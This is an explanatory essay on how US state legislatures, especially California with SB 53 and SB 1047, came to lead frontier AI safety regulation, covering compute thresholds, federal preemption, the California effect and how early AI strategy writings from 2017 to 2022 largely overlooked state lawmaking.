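# State Legislatures and Partisan Politics in US Frontier AI Governance: What Early AI Strategy Did Not Foresee

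## Frontier AI, theories of impact and the powers of US states

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other companies build them, at very high cost. State legislatures passed the first binding US safety rules specific to these models. California and New York enacted laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. Congress has passed no comparable law, and whether it should override the state laws has become a political fight.

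Between 2017 and 2021, most people planning for advanced AI expected the important decisions to come mainly from national executives, AI companies and international bodies. State legislatures seem to have had little place in those plans. How much this omission mattered depends a good deal on what a US state can require AI companies to do, and on who can overrule the state.

### Theories of impact and venues

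People who work on reducing AI risk often ask what a project's theory of impact is, meaning a stated account of how the work is supposed to lead to a good outcome, and through whose decisions. For example, a researcher who devises a test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may hope that a company's safety staff will adopt it and hold back any model that fails. Or she may hope that a national regulator will require the test, or that a state senator's aide will write it into a bill. Each route requires her to convince a different person by a different date.

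A venue is an institution that can make a binding decision on an issue, such as a legislature, an agency, a court or a treaty body. Any theory of impact that depends on public policy needs at least one venue, even if nobody names it. Good analysis can still fail if it goes to a venue that never acts, or if a different venue acts and officials there don't know about the analysis.

### How the laws define a frontier model

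A legislature that wants to regulate frontier models has to define them in terms that a company's lawyers can apply. Most such laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is typical. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law covers models that are general in their output, suit a wide range of tasks, were trained on a broad set of data and took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication.

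The usual estimate of the total is simple enough to do by hand:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 comes from the way training works. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (Many recent models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for those the formula takes only the active part.)

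A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (10^12) × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold by a factor of about 17.

California also counts computation used after the original training run, which Orrick notes includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) and other material changes to the model. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run would cross the threshold if it used another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning.

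Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a proxy for danger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the leading American ones and had apparently needed far less computing power. In the findings that open SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators accepted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. For the present, however, they narrowed the law's reach. California and New York reserve their main duties for large frontier developers, companies that pass the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

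### How a state makes law

State lawmaking resembles the federal process but is smaller in scale and usually faster. A legislator introduces a bill, often one that an outside group has helped to write or promote. A committee holds hearings, amends the bill and votes on it, or lets it die without a vote. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber votes on it. If it passes, it goes through much the same process in the other chamber. (Nebraska is the only state with a single chamber.) If the second chamber changes the text, the first has to agree to the changes before the bill can go to the governor.

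SB 53 shows how late a bill's wording can change. The bill began in the Senate, and an analysis by the California Legislature (2025) names three advocacy groups as its source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. On 5 September 2025 the Assembly, the lower house, adopted amendments that gave the bill its final name and form. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate accepted them eight days later by 29 votes to 8. On 29 September the bill became Chapter 138 of that year's statutes. An organisation that wanted to influence the final text had to be in contact with Sacramento in late summer.

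A governor can veto a bill, and in most states the veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it, which seldom happens. One official can therefore stop a measure that has majority support in both houses, and the threat of a veto is often enough. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) describes a Connecticut bill on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by AI systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat. The bill passed the state senate in April 2024 and seemed to have significant support in the house. Industry opponents then persuaded Governor Ned Lamont to threaten a veto, and the bill went no further that session.

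Colorado did pass a version of the same draft, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 despite serious misgivings. Legislators later postponed the law and then, in 2026, cut it back heavily. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a similar bill in 2025. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report (Levy, 2026), found that after governors blocked their broad bills, lawmakers responded with narrower ones.

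Legislative calendars limit when states can pass bills. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracking page from the government-relations firm MultiState. Of the 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over from 2025. In the other 21, sponsors had to reintroduce them. New Mexico's even-year session lasts no more than 30 days and is limited to budget matters, bills the governor vetoed the year before, and whatever else the governor puts on the agenda. MultiState estimates that fewer than 15% of the bills introduced in state legislatures become law.

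Enforcing a state law commonly falls to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, whom voters elect in most states. Under SB 53, the attorney general brings cases for civil penalties against developers who break the law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such a law is easier to pass because it does not require a specialist AI regulator, but enforcement depends heavily on whether a busy general-purpose legal office chooses to pursue a technically difficult case.

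### Why a state may regulate AI companies

The US Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. These include a general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare, which lawyers call the police power. A state legislature therefore needs no special permission to regulate AI, just as it needs none to regulate restaurants or insurance.

A state can also regulate companies headquartered elsewhere by writing its law to cover every firm that does business in the state, as California did with its 2018 privacy law. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) points out that such a law is much harder to escape than one that covers only companies incorporated locally. But courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as forbidding states to burden interstate trade too heavily, and opponents can challenge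 state AI laws on this ground, among others.

A state such as California cannot restrict the export of AI chips, change visa rules for foreign researchers or decide how the military uses AI, and it has little scope to make international agreements. State legislatures were therefore the wrong venue for anyone whose theory of impact depended on a treaty or on control of the chip supply. But a state can, as readily as Congress, require companies to publish their safety plans or report accidents.

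### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into two main types.

Under express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. For example, a federal AI act might bar states from regulating the training of frontier models. Such acts often include a savings clause, which protects some kinds of state law from preemption, and much of the bargaining over a preemption bill is about what that clause should protect.

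Courts can infer preemption from the structure and purpose of a federal law even if it does not mention state law. This implied preemption takes two forms. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot regulate the same field. Nuclear safety is the standard example. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, if a state required developers to publish the results of their biological-weapons tests and a federal statute made those results secret, the federal statute would preempt the state's rule.

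When it is unclear whether a federal law overrides state law, the Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. The Congressional Research Service warns that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. In a 2016 decision, the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law, and lower courts have since disagreed on this point.

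Congress's past behavior is a better guide to the politics of preemption than legal doctrine is. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) studied earlier technologies, from air travel to genetically modified food. They found that Congress has usually stepped in to stop conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to restrain a single state whose rule was about to bind everyone, or to make use of federal expertise. It has rarely displaced state law without putting a federal rule in its place, for legal as well as political reasons. On their reading, the Supreme Court does not allow Congress merely to forbid states to legislate in a field; Congress must enact a federal scheme that itself regulates private conduct.

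Applying their test to AI, they judged the case for federal rules strongest for the development of frontier models, because the market is national and the federal government is building its own expertise. But in September 2025 they saw little sign of the conflicting state rules that would make federal action urgent. CCIA (2026), a trade association of computer and communications firms, argues that differing state definitions and duties already raise costs and create legal uncertainty. This argument has some force for AI law as a whole, where states regulate chatbots, hiring tools and insurance decisions in many different ways. It is weaker for frontier models, because American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

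### The California effect

California's rules often govern what happens far beyond the state. This is called the California effect, and it can work through companies or other governments.

The company route starts with California's leverage over AI companies, which usually are both based in the state and want to sell there. Brookings counted 32 of the 50 leading AI companies on a Forbes list as Californian, and the state produces 14.5% of US economic output. A company must then choose between running a separate version of its product or procedure for California and following the California rule everywhere. If separate versions cost more than the rule does, the company follows the rule everywhere, and people in Ohio benefit from a law that none of their representatives voted for.

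The second route is for other governments to copy the law's text. A smaller state that copies a bill a large state has already tested avoids the work of drafting its own, and the bill's sponsors can answer the objection that nobody could comply with it. When Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the same two routes for European Union rules and called them the Brussels effect.

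Car emissions are the classic case. In the early 1960s California set the country's first limits on them in response to smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that, after losing, the industry argued that California was a special case and that no other state need follow. Then New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own rules, and carmakers, fearing a dozen different standards, asked for a national one. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules but allowed California, whose rules came first, to seek a waiver. Carmakers could accept having two standards.

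Frontier AI looks like a good candidate for the effect, at least where the rules concern how a developer works. A company cannot sensibly train separate models for California and Texas, and anyone can read a safety framework that it publishes in California. OpenAI has come to treat state laws this way. According to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026 and spoke of a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for the national market.

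The effect is far from automatic, though, and it fails in several ways:

- **Separate compliance is cheap.** A chatbot company can show a warning, or ask for proof of age, only to users in the states that require it. The rule then stops at the border.
- **Leaving is cheaper than complying.** A company may withhold a product or give up the market. Brookings gave the example of Anthropic, which in 2024 was limiting its business in the European Union. Walking away from California would cost an AI company much more, since its staff and many of its customers are there.
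- **Other large states pull in a different direction.** Texas and Florida have passed technology laws of their own from a conservative point of view. If their demands are incompatible with California's, no single rule can satisfy everyone.
- **A court strikes the law down, or Congress displaces it.** In 2014 Vermont required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Barack Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that barred state labelling rules.

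Fu and Phillips-Robins explain Vermont's defeat mainly by the broad agreement among experts that the food posed no additional risk, and by the similar bills or ballot measures pending in about half the states. Food companies went to Congress because the rule was spreading. A state law gains influence when other states may copy it, but that prospect also leads the industry to ask Congress to remove it.

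### Why the states moved first

California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 set the pattern. Congress had passed no general privacy law, the European Union had just brought a strict one into force, and public opinion had been turning against technology companies for several years. California acted alone, and other states followed. By early 2025, at least nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws, by Kohler's count. Most of these laws also regulated automated decisions or profiling, so states were already regulating some uses of AI before they passed laws specifically about it.

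The same episode shows how a state law can get in the way of a national one. In 2022 Congress came close to passing a federal privacy act. Members from California, including House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, worried that it would give their constituents weaker protection than they already had, although some analyses found the federal bill stronger overall. The two parties also disagreed over whether to exempt California's law from preemption. Congress ran out of time to pass the bill. Brookings treats this as a warning, but allows that the outcome may be partly due to the Speaker happening to be from California.

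AI legislation has followed a similar course. Congress needs agreement between two chambers that different parties may control, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. In many states, one party holds both chambers and the governor's office, known as a trifecta, and can pass a bill whenever its own members agree. This helps Republicans as much as Democrats. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by 1 July 2026, 61% of states with Republican trifectas and 69% of those with Democratic ones had enacted at least one AI law that year, based on a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy. States can also legislate to influence federal policy. A state that acts early may force Congress to respond, or at least gain a stronger position when federal negotiators decide which state rules survive.

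The number of state AI bills has grown very quickly. MultiState tracked fewer than 200 in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) gives the latest figures for 2026 from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which counted 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted.

| Who counted | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2024 | 635 | 99 |
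| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 145 |
| New York University, in Brennen | 2025 | not given | 159 |
| New York University, in Brennen | 2026, to 1 July | not given | 109 |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, in Niparko | 2026 | 1,539 | 280 |

These counts are not directly comparable because each organisation decides for itself what an AI bill is. MultiState, for example, includes self-driving cars, facial recognition and money for AI education. The jump from 145 or 159 laws to 280 may therefore reflect different definitions as much as increased lawmaking. In the only like-for-like comparison for 2026, New York University counted 109 new laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states that had enacted any fell from 39 to 29.

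The totals are also a poor measure of activity on frontier AI. Of the 41 states that passed AI laws in 2024, 22 acted against AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, 17 dealt with AI in political advertising, and 16 set up bodies to study the technology. Only California, New York and Illinois have laws that require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

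## Where the early plans expected decisions to be made

Several of the best-known early plans for governing advanced AI came from researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with large social benefits. Between 2017 and 2021 they wrote career guides, a research agenda and a survey of government powers. Each writer had to name, or at least assume, who would make the important decisions, though none was trying to forecast which legislature would pass the first frontier AI law.

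Some of these texts did discuss domestic politics and public opinion, and one author singled out California in 2017. By 2022, two researchers were predicting that federal AI regulation would probably start with the states.

### Advice on where to work

In his introduction to the first episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) asked who would decide when a smarter-than-human AI system was safe to deploy. He then asked about organisations that might release a system too early in order to beat a competitor, and about the world's top militaries, which might need an international treaty to prevent an arms race.

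His guest, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had just written a guide for people who wanted to work on such questions. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017) separated short-term issues, such as driverless cars and biased algorithms, from long-term ones, which would arise mainly when AI was much more advanced. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems, and he thought this neglected part probably mattered more.

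Brundage suggested that readers who wanted to put long-term policy into practice could work in the executive or legislative branch of a prominent country, at the United Nations or the European Commission, or at a key company. His American examples were the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress, where he thought a job as an analyst on the science committee might be particularly useful. He acknowledged that the best place to work would depend on policies that people had yet to develop.

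In his advice on short-term policy, Brundage told readers to treat local and state jobs mainly as a way to gain experience. He made an exception for especially prominent jurisdictions that might set an example for other states or the federal government, and named only California. This is the copying route of the California effect, described eight years before SB 53. However, he left the states out of his suggestions for long-term policy, so a reader worried about catastrophic risks would have had to notice the remark about California in the short-term advice and apply it to the long term.

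80,000 Hours has edited the guide since 2017, and its reading list now includes a post from 2022, but the advice on where to work still looks like the original. Brundage writes there that OpenAI did not exist two years earlier and that the European Parliament had recently asked the Commission to explore policies for AI and robotics. Both remarks fit 2017. The sentence about California comes shortly before the remark about the European Parliament and is probably just as old.

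The guide treats party politics mostly as a question of timing. Brundage advised readers to be ready to move into or out of government during big shifts in power, and to be opportunistic if a new political climate favoured a different agency. He did not discuss whether the parties might come to disagree about AI itself.

Niel Bowerman, a specialist in AI policy careers, made a more detailed case for working on the subject in the United States in 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019). The organisation revised the article in July 2023, so the current page is an unreliable guide to what he wrote. Giving Compass, a website for donors, quoted the earlier version, in which Bowerman named DeepMind and OpenAI as the leading companies working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could outperform people at most economically valuable work. The current page adds Anthropic,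 which did not exist in 2019, and discusses a possible licensing regime for AI.

Bowerman's main claim, which stayed the same through the revision, was that the US government would probably be a key actor in developing and using advanced AI, and that there was room for hundreds of people to build relevant expertise. For the original article, 80,000 Hours spoke to three senior US government officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several outside advisers to government, as well as researchers and people at foundations, but it mentioned no state officials.

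Even after the 2023 revision, the government employers 80,000 Hours suggests by name are federal: the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, the White House science office and the State Department. Its suggested topics include diplomacy, visa restrictions, controls on foreign investment and military use of AI. Most of these are outside a state's authority, though the list also includes safety standards and evaluations.

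The article also tries to quantify an official's influence. On the revised page, 80,000 Hours divides federal spending by the number of officials at each level, and gets about $425 million a year for each of some 4,000 political appointees. It treats this figure as closer to an upper limit than an estimate, and acknowledges that much of an official's influence has nothing to do with budgets. The second caveat is important here because a legislative aide who drafts a reporting requirement for AI companies may control no budget, and her work would then have a value of zero under this method.

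### International control and domestic politics

Researchers had more freedom than careers advisers to consider venues where nobody was yet hiring. Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, first drafted a research agenda for the new field in July 2017. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), as the agenda was titled, defined the problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions for advanced AI.

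He asked readers to imagine that, in a year's time, a leading AI company concludes that a big push would give it superhuman capabilities in areas such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. He then asked what researchers should advise AI companies, governments, NGOs and the public to do. Any legislature would have little time to pass a law on that schedule. Most decisions would fall to the company's leaders and to any officials they chose to tell or who found out anyway.

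Much of the agenda is about avoiding a race between countries. Dafoe described four kinds of international body that might help, in order of increasing power:

- an agency that sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance
- a body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also checks compliance and authorises states to impose sanctions
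- an institution strong enough to enforce the rules itself
- an authority that develops the technology under its own control, as some American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946

He then asked whether countries would agree to any of this. He suggested that cooperation is more likely when the parties see a strong common interest, trust each other, agree on what a deal should contain, can verify it easily, lose little if somebody cheats, and have little reason to cheat themselves. He thought AI looked unpromising on the last four conditions but might do better on the first two. He was optimistic about trust because China and the West had a relatively cooperative relationship compared with the rivals in other arms races, a judgement that has held up poorly.

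Dafoe devoted a chapter to "domestic and mass politics", which is evidence that the field did not ignore the subject. Most of the chapter is about how AI might affect politics. Cheap surveillance could strengthen authoritarian governments, job losses could increase inequality, and AI filters on political news could worsen political sorting. In a footnote, he cited research that found that districts more exposed to automation gave more support to Donald Trump in 2016. Elsewhere in the agenda, he listed federalism, free elections and independent courts among the safeguards that countries have used against tyranny.

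In a short passage on public opinion, Dafoe considered influence in the other direction. He noted that public feeling had helped bring about bans on genetically modified crops and nuclear energy. He also described the American reaction to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade the public that the satellite was not significant, but within months public alarm had redirected US technology policy and led to the creation of the research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe asked whether regulating AI or taxing AI companies could "become a new target of political campaigns", as he thought was already happening in Europe. This happened in the United States in 2026.

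Dafoe also asked which groups would have distinct views on AI. His examples included cultures, religions, economic classes and demographic categories, but not political parties. He judged the questions in this chapter of the agenda generally less relevant if AGI arrived within ten years. Newsom signed SB 53 seven years after the agenda came out, so domestic politics produced binding law within the period for which Dafoe had given it lower priority.

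By 2019 Dafoe was presenting domestic politics as a near-term problem. His slides for a talk that year, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, listed four domestic challenges from AI. Three were effects of the technology: lost jobs and inequality, surveillance and control, and influence over people. The fourth was "Fearful backlash; clumsy policy". This is probably the closest thing in the main early texts to a prediction of a wave of popular legislation, and Dafoe worded it as a hazard. Someone who expects domestic lawmaking to be fearful and clumsy may well prepare to limit the damage, and may be slower to draft a bill.

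The same slides propose further research on what levers the US government has over AI companies and what levers the companies have over it. The second question covers lobbying, so the research programme included industry pressure on Washington. The slides also summarise opinion surveys by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, in which women, poorer people and those with less education or no background in computer science were the most concerned about AI. Again, the summary describes people by demographic group, not by party.

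### The asset-decision model

*AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (Dafoe, 2020) proposed a two-stage asset-decision model of how research can influence decisions made years later, when nobody yet knows who will make them.

In the first stage, research produces assets such as technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared understanding of the risks, competent advisers, and experts with credibility and connections. In the second stage, which may come much later, somebody makes an important decision about AI, and the assets help them make it well.

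Suppose a researcher spends 2019 studying how countries could verify a treaty on AI. The countries never negotiate one, and nobody uses her report. But while writing it, she learns how much computing power large training runs need and how an outsider might check a developer's figures. She also trains two assistants and earns a reputation for accuracy. When a legislator's office wants to know in 2024 where to set a compute threshold, she can answer within a day because of the work she did on the report.

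Dafoe contrasted this with a "product model", in which the value of research lies in written answers to specific questions. That model suits vaccine research, where everyone knows what the finished product should do. In AI governance, he estimated, perhaps 80% of the value comes from assets other than the written product. He included the expertise and authority that researchers gain, a larger network of people in the field, and the training and placement of junior staff. He called this the field-building model. The figure is a rough personal estimate and would be hard to test, since nobody keeps records of reputation or contacts.

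He added that a funder who accepts all this may still do best to reward good written work. Governments justify spending on basic science partly by the skilled people and new firms it produces, but they award grants mainly on the merits of the research. People seldom acquire expertise or credibility without trying to answer a real question.

The essay is also sceptical about detailed planning. Dafoe predicted that any attempt to solve the international control of AI many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail", but he thought it worth making because it would leave the people involved better prepared. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his work helped the physicist Leo Szilard to foresee the danger of an arms race. But the outcome of the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on spies, the details of how to make a bomb, and the personalities of a few officials, which no one could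 have usefully planned for in 1913. In Dafoe's view, Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan, distorted it and argued for it badly.

The 2020 essay contains a partial defence against the charge that early strategy missed the state legislatures. If plans made years ahead nearly always fail, a wrong guess about where decisions would be made is to be expected, and a community that has built up general expertise can take it to whichever institution turns out to matter.

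The strength of the defence depends on which assets the community has built. Knowledge of how training works is as useful in Sacramento as in Geneva, but personal connections transfer less easily. A researcher who has spent five years getting to know staff at the National Security Council has no particular standing with the chair of a state senate committee. Dafoe concluded that experts need trusted access to those who have power "in the room". To earn this access in advance, they have to guess which institution will make the decisions.

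Dafoe's examples suggest whom he had in mind. He wrote that the decisions that matter might be made by "AI researchers, activists, public intellectuals, CEOs, generals, diplomats, or heads of state". The list includes no legislators, judges or governors. This is limited evidence, since he was giving illustrations in a single sentence and referred to policymakers in general elsewhere. But these are the people who would matter in a military or diplomatic crisis, or in a company's decision to release a dangerous system, and many people in the field had those cases in mind in 2020.

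The rest of the essay is broader than the list. Dafoe distinguished a "superintelligence perspective", which emphasises one or a few vastly capable systems, from views of AI as a diverse ecology of systems or as a general-purpose technology like electricity. On the first view, people trying to reduce the risk should concentrate on the groups most likely to build such a system. On the other views, existing social institutions are more likely to shape the outcome, and people trying to reduce the risk need to work with many more of them. He argued for a broad portfolio covering all three views. He did not mention state legislatures, but they fit easily into such a portfolio.

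### The federal government's tools

One of the research questions in Dafoe's slides led to a substantial report. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*, reviewed ten tools that the US government could use to influence AI for reasons of national security. They ranked them by how likely the government was to use them for that purpose:

1. federal funding for research and development
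2. restrictions on foreign investment
3. export controls
4. vetting of visa applicants
5. wider visa routes for skilled workers
6. secrecy orders on patent applications
7. voluntary screening of research papers before publication
8. the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to supply goods and services for national defence
9. antitrust enforcement
10. the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about a technology is classified from the moment it exists

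The early plans list the key decision-makers for each tool. These are mostly the president and federal departments and agencies, such as Commerce, Defense, State, Homeland Security and the Patent and Trademark Office. The Supreme Court and private litigants are listed under antitrust.

Fischer and colleagues considered only powers that already existed in law. They acknowledged that Congress could expand these powers considerably if the security concerns were serious enough, but put that among the "more extreme scenarios" outside their scope. This was a reasonable limit for a review of existing powers, so the absence of state legislatures from the report proves little by itself. It does show that eight researchers, several of them among the field's most influential, thought it worth their time to ask what the executive branch could do without a new law. None of them had produced a companion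 study of what legislatures might do by passing new laws.

The report did fairly well on its own subject. It predicted further use of export controls, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It was less accurate about the Defense Production Act, describing it as difficult to imagine why or how the government would apply the act to AI. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the act to require developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California later adopted the same threshold.

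### California and the European Union

Outside this group, observers had already noticed that California was regulating AI. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how California is approaching the ethics of AI* (2019) described a 2018 state law against using undisclosed bots to influence a sale or a vote. The law also covered bots run by companies in other states and countries, and members of Congress had introduced a bill with many of the same strategies. Although these laws dealt with bots and political deepfakes and had little to do with catastrophic risk, the California effect was already visible.

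People concerned with advanced AI gave more attention to the equivalent effect in Europe. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) spent about 90 pages on whether the European Union's planned AI Act would influence products and laws elsewhere. They tentatively concluded that parts of it would influence both, and that large US firms selling systems the Act classed as high-risk would be especially likely to apply the EU's rules abroad.

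People had been discussing for some time how valuable it was to work on AI policy in the EU. While the EU's draft law was still open to change, there was already a guide to careers in EU AI policy and at least two essays on whether people worried about advanced AI should work there. California had no comparable bill on frontier models until February 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047.

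Even so, Siegmann and Anderljung applied their argument to the United States in *Supplement to The Brussels Effect and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that the most likely path to federal AI regulation began with state regulation. Large companies would have to comply with the strictest states' rules and would then lobby for a federal rule, so that competitors operating only in laxer states did not gain an advantage. Members of Congress from the strict states would also want the federal rule to resemble the one their companies had already paid to follow. The process might break down if states adopted inconsistent rules.

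If this was right, they added, it was a reason to try to improve state rules and help them lead to federal ones. The prediction came at least a year before any state had a serious frontier AI bill. The first part was correct, but Congress has not yet fulfilled the second.

In the comments under the post, a reader who was drafting a paper on the subject argued that California could have a disproportionate effect, partly because so much advanced AI work took place there. Another participant was less sure, because companies could easily train models in data centres outside the state. This participant liked the idea that other states would see regulation by California as a credible signal, since it had so much to gain from AI, but wondered whether those states would discount it because California is heavily Democratic. This is one of the few remarks in these texts about party politics as an obstacle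 to the spread of AI rules. The first commenter replied that they would be speaking to state legislators from New York and Illinois the following week, on unrelated business, and would bring it up.

The paper under discussion was evidently Henry Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The date is from the copy on a University of Chicago website, but Josephson wrote the paper on a fellowship there in 2022, well before SB 1047. He hoped to persuade people who favoured regulating AI to give California more attention.

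Josephson looked only at the company route of the California effect, and took five conditions for it from Anu Bradford's work on the EU. The state needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. The thing it regulates must be hard to move out of reach, and companies must find it costly to make a separate version for the state. He then applied these conditions to three kinds of regulation:

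- **Rules on training data**, which would require safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. He put the chance of a California effect at about 80%, because developers could not reliably remove Californians from their datasets and would not want to train a second model.
- **Rules on computing power**, which would require safety features in any model above a set number of training operations. He put the chance at about 20%.
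- **Risk-based rules like the EU's**, for which he again estimated about 80%, partly because California and the EU would reinforce each other.

States went on to choose the approach Josephson thought least likely to spread. He had two main reasons for his low estimate. He saw little public will to regulate large models, and he thought a developer could save a copy of a model partway through training and use that copy where the rule applied. The first reason soon became much weaker, since both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The second matters less under SB 53, whose main duties fall on the company that trained the large model. The company would still have those duties if it offered Californians a less-trained copy.

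His general argument for paying attention to California has held up better than his forecast about compute rules. It also reached people who were well placed to act on it. Cullen O'Keefe, who mentored him, and Markus Anderljung, who commented on a draft, both co-wrote *AI Policy Levers*. By the end of 2022, some of the leading researchers in the field had read a case for working on California, and Anderljung had helped to write one. The state route had a few advocates, so "unforeseen" is too strong a word, but far less work went into it than into Washington or Brussels.

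The table sets out the texts in order of when their authors wrote them.

| Text | Date | Decision-makers or venues named | On states and parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage, career guide | 2017 | Congress, National Security Council, White House science office, UN, European Commission, companies | State jobs mainly for experience, except in places such as California |
| Dafoe, research agenda | 2018 | AI companies, national governments, international bodies | Asks whether AI regulation could become a campaign issue |
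| Dafoe, slides | 2019 | US government, AI companies | Warns of public backlash and clumsy policy |
| 80,000 Hours, US career guide | 2019, revised 2023 | Federal departments, intelligence agencies, White House, AI companies | Government employers suggested by name are federal |
| Dafoe, essay on impact | 2020 | Researchers, activists, public intellectuals, CEOs, generals, diplomats, heads of state | No legislators among the examples |
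| Fischer and colleagues | 2021 | President, federal departments and agencies | New legislation outside the scope |
| Siegmann and Anderljung | 2022 | European Union | Their supplement expects states to regulate before Congress |
| Josephson | Written 2022 | California | Urges more attention to California |

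## California's SB 1047: from bill to veto

SB 1047 was the first serious state bill to put safety duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the full text on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill. Economic Security California Action was worried about the market power of a few large technology companies, and Encode Justice organised young people. The third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, came from the AI safety field. In 2023 its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. So by 2024 at least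 one part of the field was putting serious effort into state legislation.

### The early text

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, describes the text as of 20 March. The bill then covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold from Biden's executive order, and any model likely to perform about as well. Wiener believed that the largest models at the time had used only about 10^25 operations.

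Most of the duties depended on whether a developer could make what the bill called a positive safety determination. To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. A model had such a capability if someone could use it to cause an extreme harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, that would be significantly more difficult to cause without it. Before training began, the developer had to work out whether it could make this determination and certify the result under penalty of perjury.

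A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill created a catch-22 by requiring companies to know what a model could do before training it, when they could find out only by training it. The committee's staff replied that the coalition had misread the text. A developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities could still train the model if it first secured the model against theft, built in a way to shut it down and wrote a safety protocol. The staff expected most developers to be in this position. But they agreed with critics that parts of the bill were too vague, including the test for models of similar performance.

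The March text would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside the state's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' certificates, issued safety guidance and accredited outside experts to check compliance. In response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to delete a model.

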